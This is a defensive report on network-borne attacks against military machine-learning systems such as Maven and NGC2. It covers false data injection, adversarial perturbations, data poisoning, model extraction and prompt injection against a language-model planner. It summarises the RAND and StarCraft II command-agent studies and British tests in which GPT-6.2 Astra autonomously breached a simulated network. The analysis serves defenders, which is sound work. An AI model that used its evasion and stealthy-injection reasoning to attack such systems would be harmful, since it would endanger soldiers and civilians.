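# Network-Borne Attacks on Military Machine-Learning Systems, and What Firewalls and Network Segmentation Can Stop

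## AI battle management systems, their networks and the basic kinds of attack

A battle management system is software that gathers data on a fight, shows it to commanders in a single picture and helps them assign forces and weapons. Armies have used computers for parts of this work for decades, usually with separate programs for artillery, supply and airspace. Systems now entering service combine data from these areas and analyse it with machine-learning models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples. Nearly everything these models process arrives over a network, from cameras, radars, allied headquarters and soldiers' tablets. An adversary who can influence that traffic may be able to mislead the models without breaking into the computers that run them.

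### Maven, NGC2 and their counterparts abroad

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The US government owns the platform, and Palantir, a data-integration company, develops it. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. In 2024 the Maven deployment at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 distinct data sources, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Image models label possible targets in satellite pictures and drone video, and each possible target appears in a yellow box on the user's screen. The user can select a target, compare available strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch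 its effects through the same feeds. Before Maven, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, this took eight or nine systems, and people moved detections by hand.

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000 in September. It also quotes officials who credit the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day. Maven processes about 6 million pages of text daily, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Until October 2026, the Marine Corps' licence covered only certain commands, and only on SIPRNet, the network that US forces use for secret information. Every Marine command can now reach Maven through any network its members have permission to use, which probably gives defenders more entry points to monitor.

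The Army's Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is a broader platform meant to serve everyone from the soldier to the corps commander. It replaces separate programs for fires, logistics and airspace with common data. The data layer is the shared store through which a battle management system's applications exchange data, and the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (release of 31 July 2026) calls it the heart of NGC2. By August, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, the platform held more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, for tasks from radio communications to drone operations. The data travel by private 5G (a mobile-phone network the Army runs for itself), satellite and terrestrial links.

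Three companies supply most of the data layer. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) names Anduril as the lead. Anduril's Lattice software and Palantir's Foundry move data between field devices and the cloud, and a smaller firm, Raft, provides the registries of available data and the tools that convert one format into another. This design lets a new application connect once, to the data layer, instead of separately to each sensor. It also makes any false track that enters the layer available to every application with permission to read it.

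Anduril won an NGC2 contract worth up to $1.8 billion on 30 September, and in October the Army chose nine companies to build further applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). Delivery to I Corps, which commands Army troops in the Indo-Pacific, is under way. The corps's commander said that equipping all of it by the end of fiscal 2027 depends on funding (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). Ceder puts that year's budget request at $904 million and Axios puts it at $4 billion, but the two figures may not cover the same things. An Army memo criticised the security of an early prototype in 2025, and in recent testing the platform automatically quarantined an application that had behaved unusually.

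Several other countries have comparable systems. Ukraine's DELTA combines situational awareness, intelligence, planning and combat mission management. Germany will be the first country to receive access to it, though not to Ukrainian combat data, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (2026). Britain is building a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons. Soldiers used it in an exercise in May 2026, and the government allotted it a further £1.8 billion in June, according to Rozouvan in *UK DIP 2026*. China's air force has shown an AI planner that ranks targets, sequences the waves of an air attack and assigns tasks, according to 彭 (2026) in *解放軍為協調大規模空襲推出新AI 自動排序攻擊目標、分配作戰任務*, a Taiwanese report that follows the South China Morning Post. Russia and Israel have also adopted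 such systems, according to Bresnick and Probasco (2026) in *The Data Is the Target*.

### The models inside

An image detector takes a picture or a video frame and returns a set of boxes, each with a label such as "tank" and usually a confidence score. The detectors in Maven come from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the Pentagon's mapping agency. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, their detections feed multiple other platforms. A detector works best on pictures that resemble its training data, so its performance can get worse even without an attack. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of Maven's early development, Probasco (2024) recounts how soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had to go back to the developers.

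Sensor fusion combines several sensors' reports into one estimate of what is there. The simplest version weights each report by one divided by the square of its stated error. Suppose one radar places a vehicle 10.0 km along a road with a typical error of 0.1 km, and another places it at 10.6 km with an error of 0.3 km. The weights are 100 and about 11, so the fused position is 10.06 km, close to the more precise radar's reading. Real fusion software must also decide which reports concern the same object, and may use a trained model to do so.

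Planners propose actions based on the picture of the battle. They can be built with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score for the results, and adjusts itself towards actions that score well. Maven has an algorithm that proposes and ranks assets for a strike, but nothing in CSIS's account indicates that Palantir trained it this way. A planner trained by reinforcement learning relies on the picture it receives, so if the picture is wrong, it can produce a plan that suits the false picture rather than the real battle.

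Language models process the written material. In Maven, they answer questions about documents that users upload, and they run assistants that can access other tools and data. Maven has used Anthropic's Claude for this, but in 2026 the Pentagon ordered its vendors to remove Claude, and Anthropic is contesting the designation behind that order in court. A defender therefore cannot count on the model staying the same, and test results for one model may not hold for its successor.

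These models also use one another's outputs. CSIS describes a Palantir example from March 2026 in which detections from an outside AI system entered Maven and were then given to language-model assistants to analyse. An image detector's wrong label can therefore end up stated as fact in a written summary, separated from the image that caused the error.

### One report's journey through an invented brigade

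Real systems are too large and too secret to trace in full, so this section uses an invented brigade as its example. The brigade's battle management system has four feeds: drone video, radar tracks, a partner nation's tracks, and text reports from soldiers. It also has three models. An image detector processes the video, a track-fusion model merges the two sets of tracks with the detector's results, and a language-model planner drafts courses of action from the merged picture and the text reports. All of these components exchange data through one data layer.

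This example follows a hypothetical case from Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), in which a ground radar detects a suspected enemy tank and a drone goes to confirm it. The radar's software turns a series of echoes into a track consisting of an identifier, a position, a speed, a time and a stated error. It puts the track into a message in an agreed format and sends it by radio in packets that carry the sender's and receiver's addresses. At the edge of the brigade's network, a firewall checks the addresses and the type of traffic against its rules and lets the packets through. A gateway program then converts the message into the data layer's format and stores it.

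The fusion model now finds one of the partner's tracks close by, treats the two as a single vehicle, and writes a combined position back to the data layer. A symbol appears on the headquarters map. An officer sends a nearby drone to look, the video comes back over 5G, and the image detector labels the vehicle a tank. The planner then combines the confirmed track with a company's text report that the northern road is blocked, and drafts two options, one using artillery and one using an armed drone.

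The commander chooses, which is also how the Army describes its practice with NGC2. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) reports that in the 4th Infantry Division's exercises, trained models nominated targets from sensor data and the commander decided whether to order a fire mission. But the commander in the invented brigade sees only a symbol, a few lines of text and perhaps a video clip, produced after the radar's original message has passed through several conversions and three models. Staff can go back and examine that message if they have time, but doing so uses time the systems are supposed to save. Army leaders told Probasco's team in 2024 that they hoped for a thousand targeting decisions an hour. Shared equally among a targeting cell of 20 people, about the size of the one in that study, that would leave each person 72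 seconds per decision.

### Valid traffic and true content

A message can pass every network check on that journey and still be false. It is valid as network traffic if it comes from a permitted address, uses a permitted protocol and follows the agreed format. Where the system uses message authentication, it must also pass a cryptographic check that it came from a holder of the right key and that nobody changed it on the way. None of these checks tests whether there really is a tank at the stated place. Each of the brigade's feeds offers an example of a valid message that is false.

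| Feed | What makes the traffic valid | How the content can still be untrue |
|---|---|---|
| Drone video | An intact stream from the brigade's own drone | The camera is filming an inflatable decoy |
| Radar tracks | A well-formed track from the radar's address | The radar has a wrong fix on its own location, so every track is displaced |
| Partner's tracks | A correctly authenticated message from the partner's headquarters | An intruder in the partner's system created the track |
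| Text reports | A report from a tablet with a valid login | An enemy has captured the tablet and reports a destroyed bridge as intact |

A false message can also misstate a less obvious field than the position. In the fusion example above, suppose the second radar's message had stated an error of 0.05 km instead of 0.3 km. Its weight would rise from about 11 to 400, and the fused position would shift from 10.06 km to 10.48 km. Both error values are valid entries in that field, so a rule that checks addresses and formats would not reject either.

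Security checks can also reject a true report because its key has expired or a poor link has garbled it, and the headquarters then loses real information. Stricter checks also slow soldiers down. Axios reported that an early version of the NGC2 tablet software made troops type long passwords repeatedly, while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, until commanders pushed the vendors to redesign it.

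### The basic attacks, and two basic barriers

Bresnick and Probasco argue that the spread of AI analysis makes data corruption a possible military strategy. Attackers can corrupt data in several ways, which call for different defences.

False data injection means sending a system well-formed but untrue measurements or reports, such as a phantom tank track in the partner's feed. The fusion model may handle such a track exactly as its designers intended, because the fault is in the report.

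In an evasion attack, the adversary alters an input to make a trained model give a wrong output. A pattern painted on a real tank, for example, might lead the brigade's detector to label it a truck. The video would accurately show what was in front of the camera, and the error would arise in the model. An adversarial perturbation is a form of evasion that uses a small change to an input, calculated to cause a large change in the output.

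Data poisoning happens earlier, when an adversary corrupts a model's training data so that the model learns something wrong. The effect may not show until much later. The risk grows when data from the field go back into training, as the Army wants. An official told Heininger that the Army aims to let soldiers, as well as developers, fine-tune models at the edge, on equipment close to the fighting.

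In model extraction, an adversary copies a model's behaviour by sending it many queries and recording the answers. This does no immediate harm to the brigade's picture, but it gives the adversary a private copy on which to practise evasion. Any account that can query the model could be used to make such a copy.

The planner is also exposed to prompt injection, because it takes in text that other people wrote. Prompt injection is placing text in a language model's input that the model treats as an instruction. A text report describing the northern road could also contain such an instruction.

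A network engineer would first use firewalls and network segmentation against all of these attacks. A firewall is a device or program that passes or blocks network traffic according to rules. The brigade's firewall can refuse a track from an unknown address, so an attacker who wants to inject a phantom tank must take over or imitate a permitted sender. Network segmentation divides a network into parts with controlled crossings, so that access to one part does not give access to all. If the partner's link and the training data are in different segments, an intruder who arrives through the link must still cross a controlled boundary to poison the detector. However, both measures must leave openings for the four feeds, because the brigade cannot fight without them. The data layer is also hard to isolate because its purpose is to collect data from every segment and serve them all.

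## Listing the data paths and deciding which attackers to plan for

The brigade's firewall has openings for four live feeds, but data also reach the three models by slower routes that a network diagram may leave out. The detector was trained on labelled pictures, someone installs new versions of it, and staff load background files for the planner to read. A defender needs to list both the live feeds and the slower routes before deciding where to put barriers.

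### Tracing inputs back to their sources

The defender can draw up the list by starting at each model and tracing every input back through whatever produced it, until reaching a sensor, a person or an organisation outside the brigade's control. The fusion model, for example, takes in a vehicle's position from the radar, which calculates it from an echo and the radar's own location. The radar gets its own location from satellite navigation, so satellite navigation signals are a path into the fusion model, even though they never pass through the brigade's firewall.

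The defender also lists who supplied the model's training data, who can replace its software, and who can send it questions. For the invented brigade, the result looks like this.

| Path | What arrives | Models it reaches | Who outside the brigade can affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone video | Frames over the 5G link | Detector, then fusion model and planner | Anyone who can change the scene or interfere with the link |
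| Radar tracks | Position, speed, time and stated error | Fusion model, then planner | Anyone who can send false echoes or navigation signals, or interfere with the link |
| Partner's tracks | Finished tracks from the partner's headquarters | Fusion model, then planner | The partner's staff and suppliers, and any intruder in its network |
| Text reports | Messages from soldiers' tablets | Planner | Anyone holding a logged-in tablet, and civilians whose claims soldiers pass on |
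| Open and commercial sources | Satellite pictures, maps, digests of news and social media | Detector and planner | Data vendors, and anyone who can post online |
| Other applications | Corrected tracks, labels and summaries in the data layer | All three | Each application's vendor |
| Training data | Labelled pictures, past tracks, documents | All three, at the next training run | Labelling contractors, keepers of public data sets, and an enemy whose decoys appear in field recordings |
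| Model updates | New parameters, software and settings | All three | Model vendors and their own suppliers |
| Query interface | Questions and uploaded files, with answers going back | Planner directly, the others through applications that show their results | Anyone with a stolen login |

Comparing this list with a few days of recorded traffic takes little effort and can reveal missing paths, which show up as traffic that matches no row. If a row has no traffic, the path may be out of use, or someone may be carrying the data in on a memory stick, which the firewall never inspects. A real list would be much longer, as Maven's 179 sources suggest, but grouping sources by who can alter them would keep it usable.

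The open and commercial row is probably the easiest to underrate, because nobody in the brigade runs those sources. Maven searches information from data brokers and social media as well as from satellites and the military's own sensors, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, US planners increasingly depend on social media and online news to understand civilian populations, and AI agents are flooding those channels with synthetic content.

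Training data have a similar problem. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* argues that the United States is particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived data sets. In its hypothetical cases, a target-recognition model trained on corrupted pictures might misidentify friendly forces, and a logistics model might give critical supplies a low priority. In both cases the corruption would have happened months before the brigade switched the model on, and the live traffic would look normal.

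### Four attacker positions

What an attacker can do with these paths depends mostly on where the attacker is.

**An attacker outside the network** can change only what the sensors record, but can do so in many ways, such as painting a vehicle, setting out inflatable tanks, sending false radar echoes or interfering with satellite navigation. The firewall can't stop this because the false content enters through the brigade's own cameras and antennas. But the attacker can't choose the drone's height or angle, gets little feedback on whether the trick worked, and has to deal with each type of sensor separately, since a pattern that misleads a camera doesn't affect a radar.

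An attacker on a link, who controls a relay or has a suitable radio near the route, may be able to read, drop, delay, repeat or alter messages. Message authentication would expose altered and invented messages, and encryption would hide their content, but neither prevents the attacker from dropping or delaying a message. If a vehicle moves at 60 km/h and its tracks arrive five minutes late, the symbol on the headquarters map will be 5 km behind the vehicle, unless the software compares the time in the message with the clock.

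**An attacker on a compromised machine inside the network** has that machine's keys and permissions, so false messages sent from it pass authentication. The harm the attacker can do depends on the machine. A captured tablet can send false text reports and perhaps query the planner, while the gateway program can alter every incoming track. Intruders do get into military networks. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026) covers a reported data breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud-computing platform. The 2027 deadline is for zero trust, a design that checks every request for identity and permission, wherever on the network it comes from. Experts told Bernstein that zero trust keeps changing and has no finished state.

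**An attacker at a supplier or data source** corrupts something before the brigade receives it. The supplier then signs and delivers it as usual, so the brigade's authentication verifies the sender but doesn't detect the corruption. One success can affect every customer, though the attacker has little control over when the effect appears. The partner's headquarters is also a data source. Social media is one too in a weaker sense, and an attacker there needs only an account.

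An attacker can also move between positions. Someone at a supplier can use a malicious update to gain control of a machine inside the brigade, and someone who captures a tablet may be able to use its access to reach the gateway.

### Checking the list against NIST and ATLAS

The brigade's table is based on data flows, so it can easily miss attacks that nobody working on it has heard of. Two public catalogues help identify these attacks.

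One comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Its latest final edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). According to HSToday's *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations*, it covers attacks at every stage from training to deployment, on both predictive models, such as the brigade's detector, and generative ones, such as its planner. On 9 November NIST (2026) published a draft successor, open for comment until 18 December, which concentrates on agentic systems, in which a model acts through other software. The draft uses the label "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition uses "AI".

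The draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) arranges attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A defender can ask about each of these for every row of the brigade's table. For the partner's tracks, the target is the fusion model and the stage is live use. The attacker's goal might be to draw artillery fire onto an empty field. To do this, the attacker must be able to write to the partner's feed and know the message format, but doesn't need to know anything about the model. The answers are quite different for the training-data row, where the attacker must know which data sets the vendor uses and get altered pictures into one of them long before the battle.

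The draft's emphasis on agents also affects how the defender rates the planner. The brigade's planner only drafts options, so a planted instruction can spoil options that an officer will read. If the Army later let the planner send out reconnaissance drones, the same instruction might move a drone.

The other catalogue is ATLAS, a public collection of attack techniques against AI systems from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. It is organised by the attacker's steps, from reconnaissance through gaining access to the final effect, and it counts access through the physical environment as one way of reaching a model. This order helps planners work out at which step the brigade could have noticed an attack. For a poisoned public data set, there may be no such step inside the brigade, and the defender then has to rely on the vendor.

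### How much an attacker gains by knowing the model

Both catalogues list possible attacks but give no probability that an enemy could carry them out. That probability depends partly on how much the attacker must know. The literature usually describes two extremes: a white-box attack, made with full knowledge of the target model, and a black-box attack, made with none.

In the 2022 RAND report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues compared attacks made with different levels of knowledge about the target model. They trained a simple neural network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and it labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. Then they attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the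 model's error. In the white-box case, they calculated the shifts on the target itself. In the other cases, the attacker had to calculate them on a substitute model it had trained, and hope that the altered pictures would also mislead the target.

| What the attacker had | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's parameters (white-box) | 65 | 8% |
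| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Neither (black-box) | 55 | 18% |

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and its architecture is the arrangement of its layers. Even the attacker who knew nothing cut the classifier's accuracy to 18%, not much better than the 10% expected from random guessing among ten equally common classes. That was a drop of 55 points out of a possible 65, or about 85% of the damage. RAND also repeated this black-box attack with heavily blurred training pictures for the substitute model, to imitate an enemy with different cameras, and accuracy fell to 20%.

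RAND concluded that the Pentagon should give priority to protecting model parameters and training data. The accuracy figures only weakly support that order of priorities. An attacker who knew only the architecture did slightly more harm than one who had only the data, and a one-point difference could easily be chance. RAND also gives a better reason, which is that an attacker without the data must collect and label pictures before starting. Even this may be a modest obstacle in war, since an enemy army can photograph its own tanks, although not through the brigade's cameras.

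The report calls its model and data set simplistic, warns that results may vary from case to case, and recommends that the Pentagon run similar studies on the models it actually uses. It also describes changing every pixel as impractical for someone who can only affect the scene. The 8% and 18% therefore apply to an attacker who can edit the picture file, which in the brigade means someone on the video link or on an internal machine. An enemy who could only paint objects in the scene would do less well. In RAND's separate trials with aerial video of a vehicle, digital attacks cut detection to nearly zero, while printed patterns were much less reliable.

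If the parameters leak, the defender can replace the model. RAND tested a version of this that splits the training data, builds a separate model from each part, and keeps the spares in reserve. Under a black-box attack, three models trained on a third of the data each fell to between 10% and 12% accuracy, compared with 18% for one model trained on all of it. RAND considers the method worthwhile only where a white-box attack is very likely.

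The attacker may already know a good deal about the brigade's planner. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) argues that adversaries need not breach the Pentagon's systems, because they can extract the logic of the publicly released models underneath them. An attacker could rehearse against the public model without appearing in the brigade's logs. RAND's percentages come from an image classifier, so they don't measure how well a rehearsed prompt injection would work against the Army's version. Still, defenders are unlikely to be far wrong if they assume that the enemy has a close substitute for the planner and a rough one for the detector.

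### Would an intruder bother with the models?

RAND's knowledge experiment delivered its attacks digitally, but the report's military scenario excluded digital delivery. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that an attacker able to alter pixels before a model processes them would already be inside the network and could launch more destructive attacks from there. They therefore assumed that the enemy would rely on physical means such as stickers, paint and reflective surfaces. If that reasoning holds, the brigade's defenders could treat network-borne deception of the models as a minor matter and concentrate on keeping intruders out.

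Part of that argument holds. An intruder who controls the gateway does not need to calculate a subtle change to a video frame, because deleting the track is far easier. Perturbed frames are useful inside a network mainly when the intruder controls only the video stream, or wants the picture to look normal to an officer who checks it. But the argument applies only to perturbed frames. Deleting a track also misleads the planner, and that attack also arrives through the network.

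The argument also relies on the assumption that an attacker inside one part of the network can reach the rest. Someone who controls the partner's feed can send false tracks but may have no way to wipe the brigade's data layer. For that attacker, false data may be the most damaging option available.

An attacker also benefits from staying unnoticed. RAND grants that an intruder can subtly manipulate data and keep its access. An attacker who wipes the data layer reveals the intrusion, and the staff will switch to voice radio and paper maps while engineers rebuild. False tracks keep doing harm until somebody notices them. In RAND's model of how a military responds to an attack on its AI, installing a software fix takes hours and developing one takes days to weeks. The time to detect the attack is "highly variable" and depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts.

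An attacker who adds false tracks slowly can go undetected for much longer. As a rough calculation, suppose the brigade's staff compare a random 1% of tracks with the original sensor data and recognise every false one they check. On average, an attacker will get about 100 false tracks onto the map before the staff catch one. That takes two days at 50 false tracks a day, but more than three months at one a day. The slower attacker can also hold each false track until it matters.

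Some points also support RAND's ranking. An intruder who only reads the brigade's plans takes less risk than one who changes anything, and many would presumably settle for that. In the first hours of an offensive, a total outage might help the enemy more than months of small errors. Because the enemy's choice will depend on timing, the defender has to plan for both quiet manipulation and destruction, and cannot safely rely on RAND's ranking of them.

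### Corrupting data that the military does not own

RAND's argument does not apply to an attacker who never enters the network, because without an intrusion the attacker has no destructive alternative to weigh. This matters for data corruption as a military strategy, a possibility Bresnick and Probasco raised in November 2026. An adversary can plant false material where a military collects its data, in commercial records or on social media, and let the military's own systems bring it in.

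Both sides have a reason to falsify data that the other's models use. Bresnick and Probasco note that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases, which would give American forces a reason to mislead those models. They also expect potentially profound consequences for civilians' use of data. If armies falsify shipping records or satellite pictures, they would also mislead the insurers and aid agencies that use them.

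However, an attacker who plants data cannot be sure that the brigade will collect a given post, that the planner will use it, or that other sources will not contradict it. The method is therefore probably better suited to slow effects, such as creating a wrong impression of which villages are empty, than to moving a particular tank at a particular time. It also takes so little effort that an attacker can try it thousands of times.

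### The falling cost of intrusion

The RAND report was written when breaking into a well-defended network required skilled people. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives an idea of how far that has changed. The institute is the British government body that tests advanced AI models, and Zero Energy is its simulation of a company network with strong security controls. Unlike the institute's earlier simulations, it has no intentional way in.

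OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its attempts, without human help. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to the AI Security Institute, the best result on a small and weakly defended network as of April was 3 successes in 10 attempts, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

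Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. Zero Energy had automated controls but no security team watching and responding, so the test could not measure whether the models would escape detection. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they started with a foothold in the network. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which made it simpler to navigate but also left fewer ways in. The institute regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do.

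For the brigade, this is mainly evidence about an attacker who already controls a machine inside the network. It suggests that such an attacker might get from a poorly placed machine to a valuable one for a few hundred dollars in computing, if nobody is watching. How easily a model could get in from outside is a different question, and the institute plans to test the two starting points separately. A military network adds obstacles that Zero Energy lacked. If it has no internet connection, for instance, the attacker would have to find a channel to the computer running the model or smuggle in a model small enough to run on the captured equipment.

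The caveat about missing safeguards is less reassuring in war than in business, because a state that runs its own model or a downloadable one would not face the safeguards a vendor imposes on its customers. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks. The gap has since narrowed, although the institute does not assume that downloadable models will match the latest jumps in capability.

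So far, real attackers seem to be using AI for more ordinary work. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in these attacks since September, with attackers working faster and at lower cost. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, so a brigade can still remove much of the present danger by patching its machines and replacing default passwords.

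### Choosing the attackers to plan for

Four questions from RAND's recommendations can help decide which attackers to plan for: whether the enemy wants to interfere with the mission, what it could plausibly do to the model's outputs, what resources it would need, and what the defender could change and with what resources. For the brigade, the answers put the attackers in a fairly clear order.

The brigade should plan first for an attacker who already controls one machine in its own network or the partner's. Soldiers will lose tablets, the partner's security is outside the brigade's control, and moving on from a first foothold is getting easier. The brigade can also do a lot about such an attacker by limiting what each machine may reach and write. Decoys and false echoes are just as certain to be used, because they are cheap and armies have always used them, but the main defence against them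 is comparing sensors, and network controls help only marginally. An attacker on a link is a lower priority if the brigade authenticates every message, but belongs near the top if even one old radar cannot authenticate its messages.

Attacks through suppliers are harder to rank. They are probably rarer, but one corrupted update could affect every brigade that uses the same detector. A brigade has neither the staff nor the access to inspect a vendor's training data, so the Army's program office would have to do it. The brigade can at most plan how to return to the previous version.

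## Estimating what altered inputs would do to each model

An attacker who reaches one of the brigade's feeds still has to alter the input enough to change a model's output, and the alteration needed is much larger for some models than for others. A pattern too faint for an officer to see can make a detector miss a tank, while a fusion model will probably go wrong only if a report contains a large error. Much of the difference comes from how many numbers each model takes as input.

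### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose such a model has 1,000 inputs, each weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and a positive score means "tank". The attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises each input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.001, so together they lower it by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0. A picture that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, and the model no longer labels it "tank".

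Random noise of the same size has much less effect, because most of the small changes it makes to the output cancel out. It typically shifts this model's output by about 0.03, roughly a thirtieth of the shift from the calculated change. Good performance in dust, in rain or over a poor radio link is therefore weak evidence that a detector would resist a calculated attack.

The number of inputs matters as much as the size of each change. If the model had 10 inputs instead of 1,000, the same attack would shift the score by only 0.01. A colour video frame of 1280 by 720 pixels contains about 2.8 million numbers, while a track message may contain a dozen.

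Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same approach to work. Their fast gradient sign method, which RAND used in its knowledge experiment, calculates the altered input x′ in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, θ is the model's parameters, and J is the error that training is meant to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which changing each number in the input would increase the error. The sign function reduces each of these directions to +1, −1 or 0, and ε sets how far each number moves. In the toy case, ε is 0.01.

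Developers can train a model on altered examples to make it more resistant to them. In the 2014 tests on handwritten digits, this cut one network's error rate on altered pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the hardened network misclassified an altered picture, its average confidence was still 81.4%, so the brigade can't count on a low confidence value to reveal an attack.

*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) lists explanations other than linearity, including the idea that models rely on features that predict the right answer but that a small change can disrupt. If this is right, some of the weakness comes from the training data, and two vendors who train on similar pictures may sell detectors that fail in similar ways.

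### A command agent in StarCraft II

In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2023), Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues at Purdue University and the US Army Research Laboratory tested the method on agents that give orders. They used a military version of the commercial strategy game StarCraft II, with army symbols, maps modelled on real terrain, and speeds and weapon ranges scaled to resemble those of real vehicles. In the TigerClaw scenario, the agent's armoured force must cross a dry riverbed with only two usable crossing points and defeat the defenders on the other side. In the NTC scenario, named after the Army's National Training Center, a similar force defends Fort Irwin against an advancing enemy.

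The team trained agents for both scenarios with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) limits how much the agent's behaviour can change in one update, and A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) trains many copies of the agent in parallel. At each step the agent receives a 256-by-256-pixel image of the map and 287 numbers, such as the units' health and positions. It then orders one of five groups, such as the tanks or the aviation, to do nothing or to attack towards one of nine areas of the map.

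The study's attacker has white-box access. It intercepts these observations and alters them before the agent receives them. A battle has no labelled right answer, so the attack treats the agent's preferred order as correct and uses the gradient sign method to make that order less likely. The team ran 100 battles for each setting. The results below are for a perturbation of 0.1, which the team considered the best compromise between doing damage and staying hidden.

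| Scenario | PPO agent | A3C agent |
|---|---|---|
| TigerClaw (attacking) | Score fell steeply; friendly aviation finished with 2% of its health, enemy aviation with 77% | Little effect, but this agent scored far below the PPO agent even without an attack |
| NTC (defending) | Score fell steeply; units retreated or went astray, and the enemy kept much more of its health | Score fell steeply |

In one TigerClaw battle, the agent destroyed most of the enemy within 100 steps when its observations were unaltered. Altered observations led it to send units towards areas with no enemy during the first 50 steps, and the enemy then destroyed those units. The NTC battles also went wrong, but the defenders' losses were only slightly higher than usual because they often never met the enemy.

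Altering only the map picture did almost as much damage as altering all the inputs, while small changes to the 287 other numbers did little. This fits the toy case, since the picture has 65,536 pixels. But the picture also shows the terrain and troop positions, so its content may matter as much as its size.

The A3C agent resisted the attack in TigerClaw, but so did a PPO agent that scored about as badly. To check whether the algorithm explained the resistance, the researchers had trained this PPO agent for only 1 million steps, compared with about 40 million for the full version. Both weak agents gave nearly the same orders across a wide range of slightly different observations, so a small change rarely altered what they did. A defender who measures only how much an attack changes a planner's output could mistake a poor planner for a robust one, and should also measure how well the planner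 performs without an attack.

How much of this applies to a real headquarters is uncertain. The enemy followed a fixed script, the agents could choose from very few orders, and no officer reviewed those orders. The agents were also not trained to resist attacks, and results at small perturbations varied widely from battle to battle. These numbers do not transfer to the invented brigade's planner, which is a language model. The study is better evidence about planners trained by reinforcement learning. It shows that such a planner can send the aviation to the wrong place even when the observation it receives looks almost right.

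### Later attacks that need less knowledge

White-box access was the study's assumption most favorable to the attacker, and later work relaxes it. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025), the attacker can read and slightly alter the agents' observations but has no access to their networks or actions. The attack trains a network to predict one agent's observations from those of its teammates, then alters the observations so that this prediction fails. The agents no longer see the same situation and stop cooperating well.

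Researchers tested the attack in 22 environments, six of them StarCraft battles and the rest food-gathering and warehouse tasks. It substantially reduced the agents' scores, and it worked about as well with 1,000 recorded steps as with 100,000. If a system recorded one step a second, an intruder would have enough data after listening for about 17 minutes. In one food-gathering task, the attacked team took up to 285% longer to finish, a delay that in battle could be as useful to the enemy as a wrong decision.

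Andam and colleagues also tried an attack that uses no recorded data and pushes each agent's observations in a different direction. It worked well in many of the simpler tasks, but in three of the six StarCraft battles it was hardly better than random noise. The recording attack generally worked well when it reached at least half the agents, so an intruder on one machine may achieve much less with it than the main results suggest.

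*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) cites a 2023 analysis of agents playing Atari games, in which even the best of the agents trained to resist altered observations remained vulnerable to some changes.

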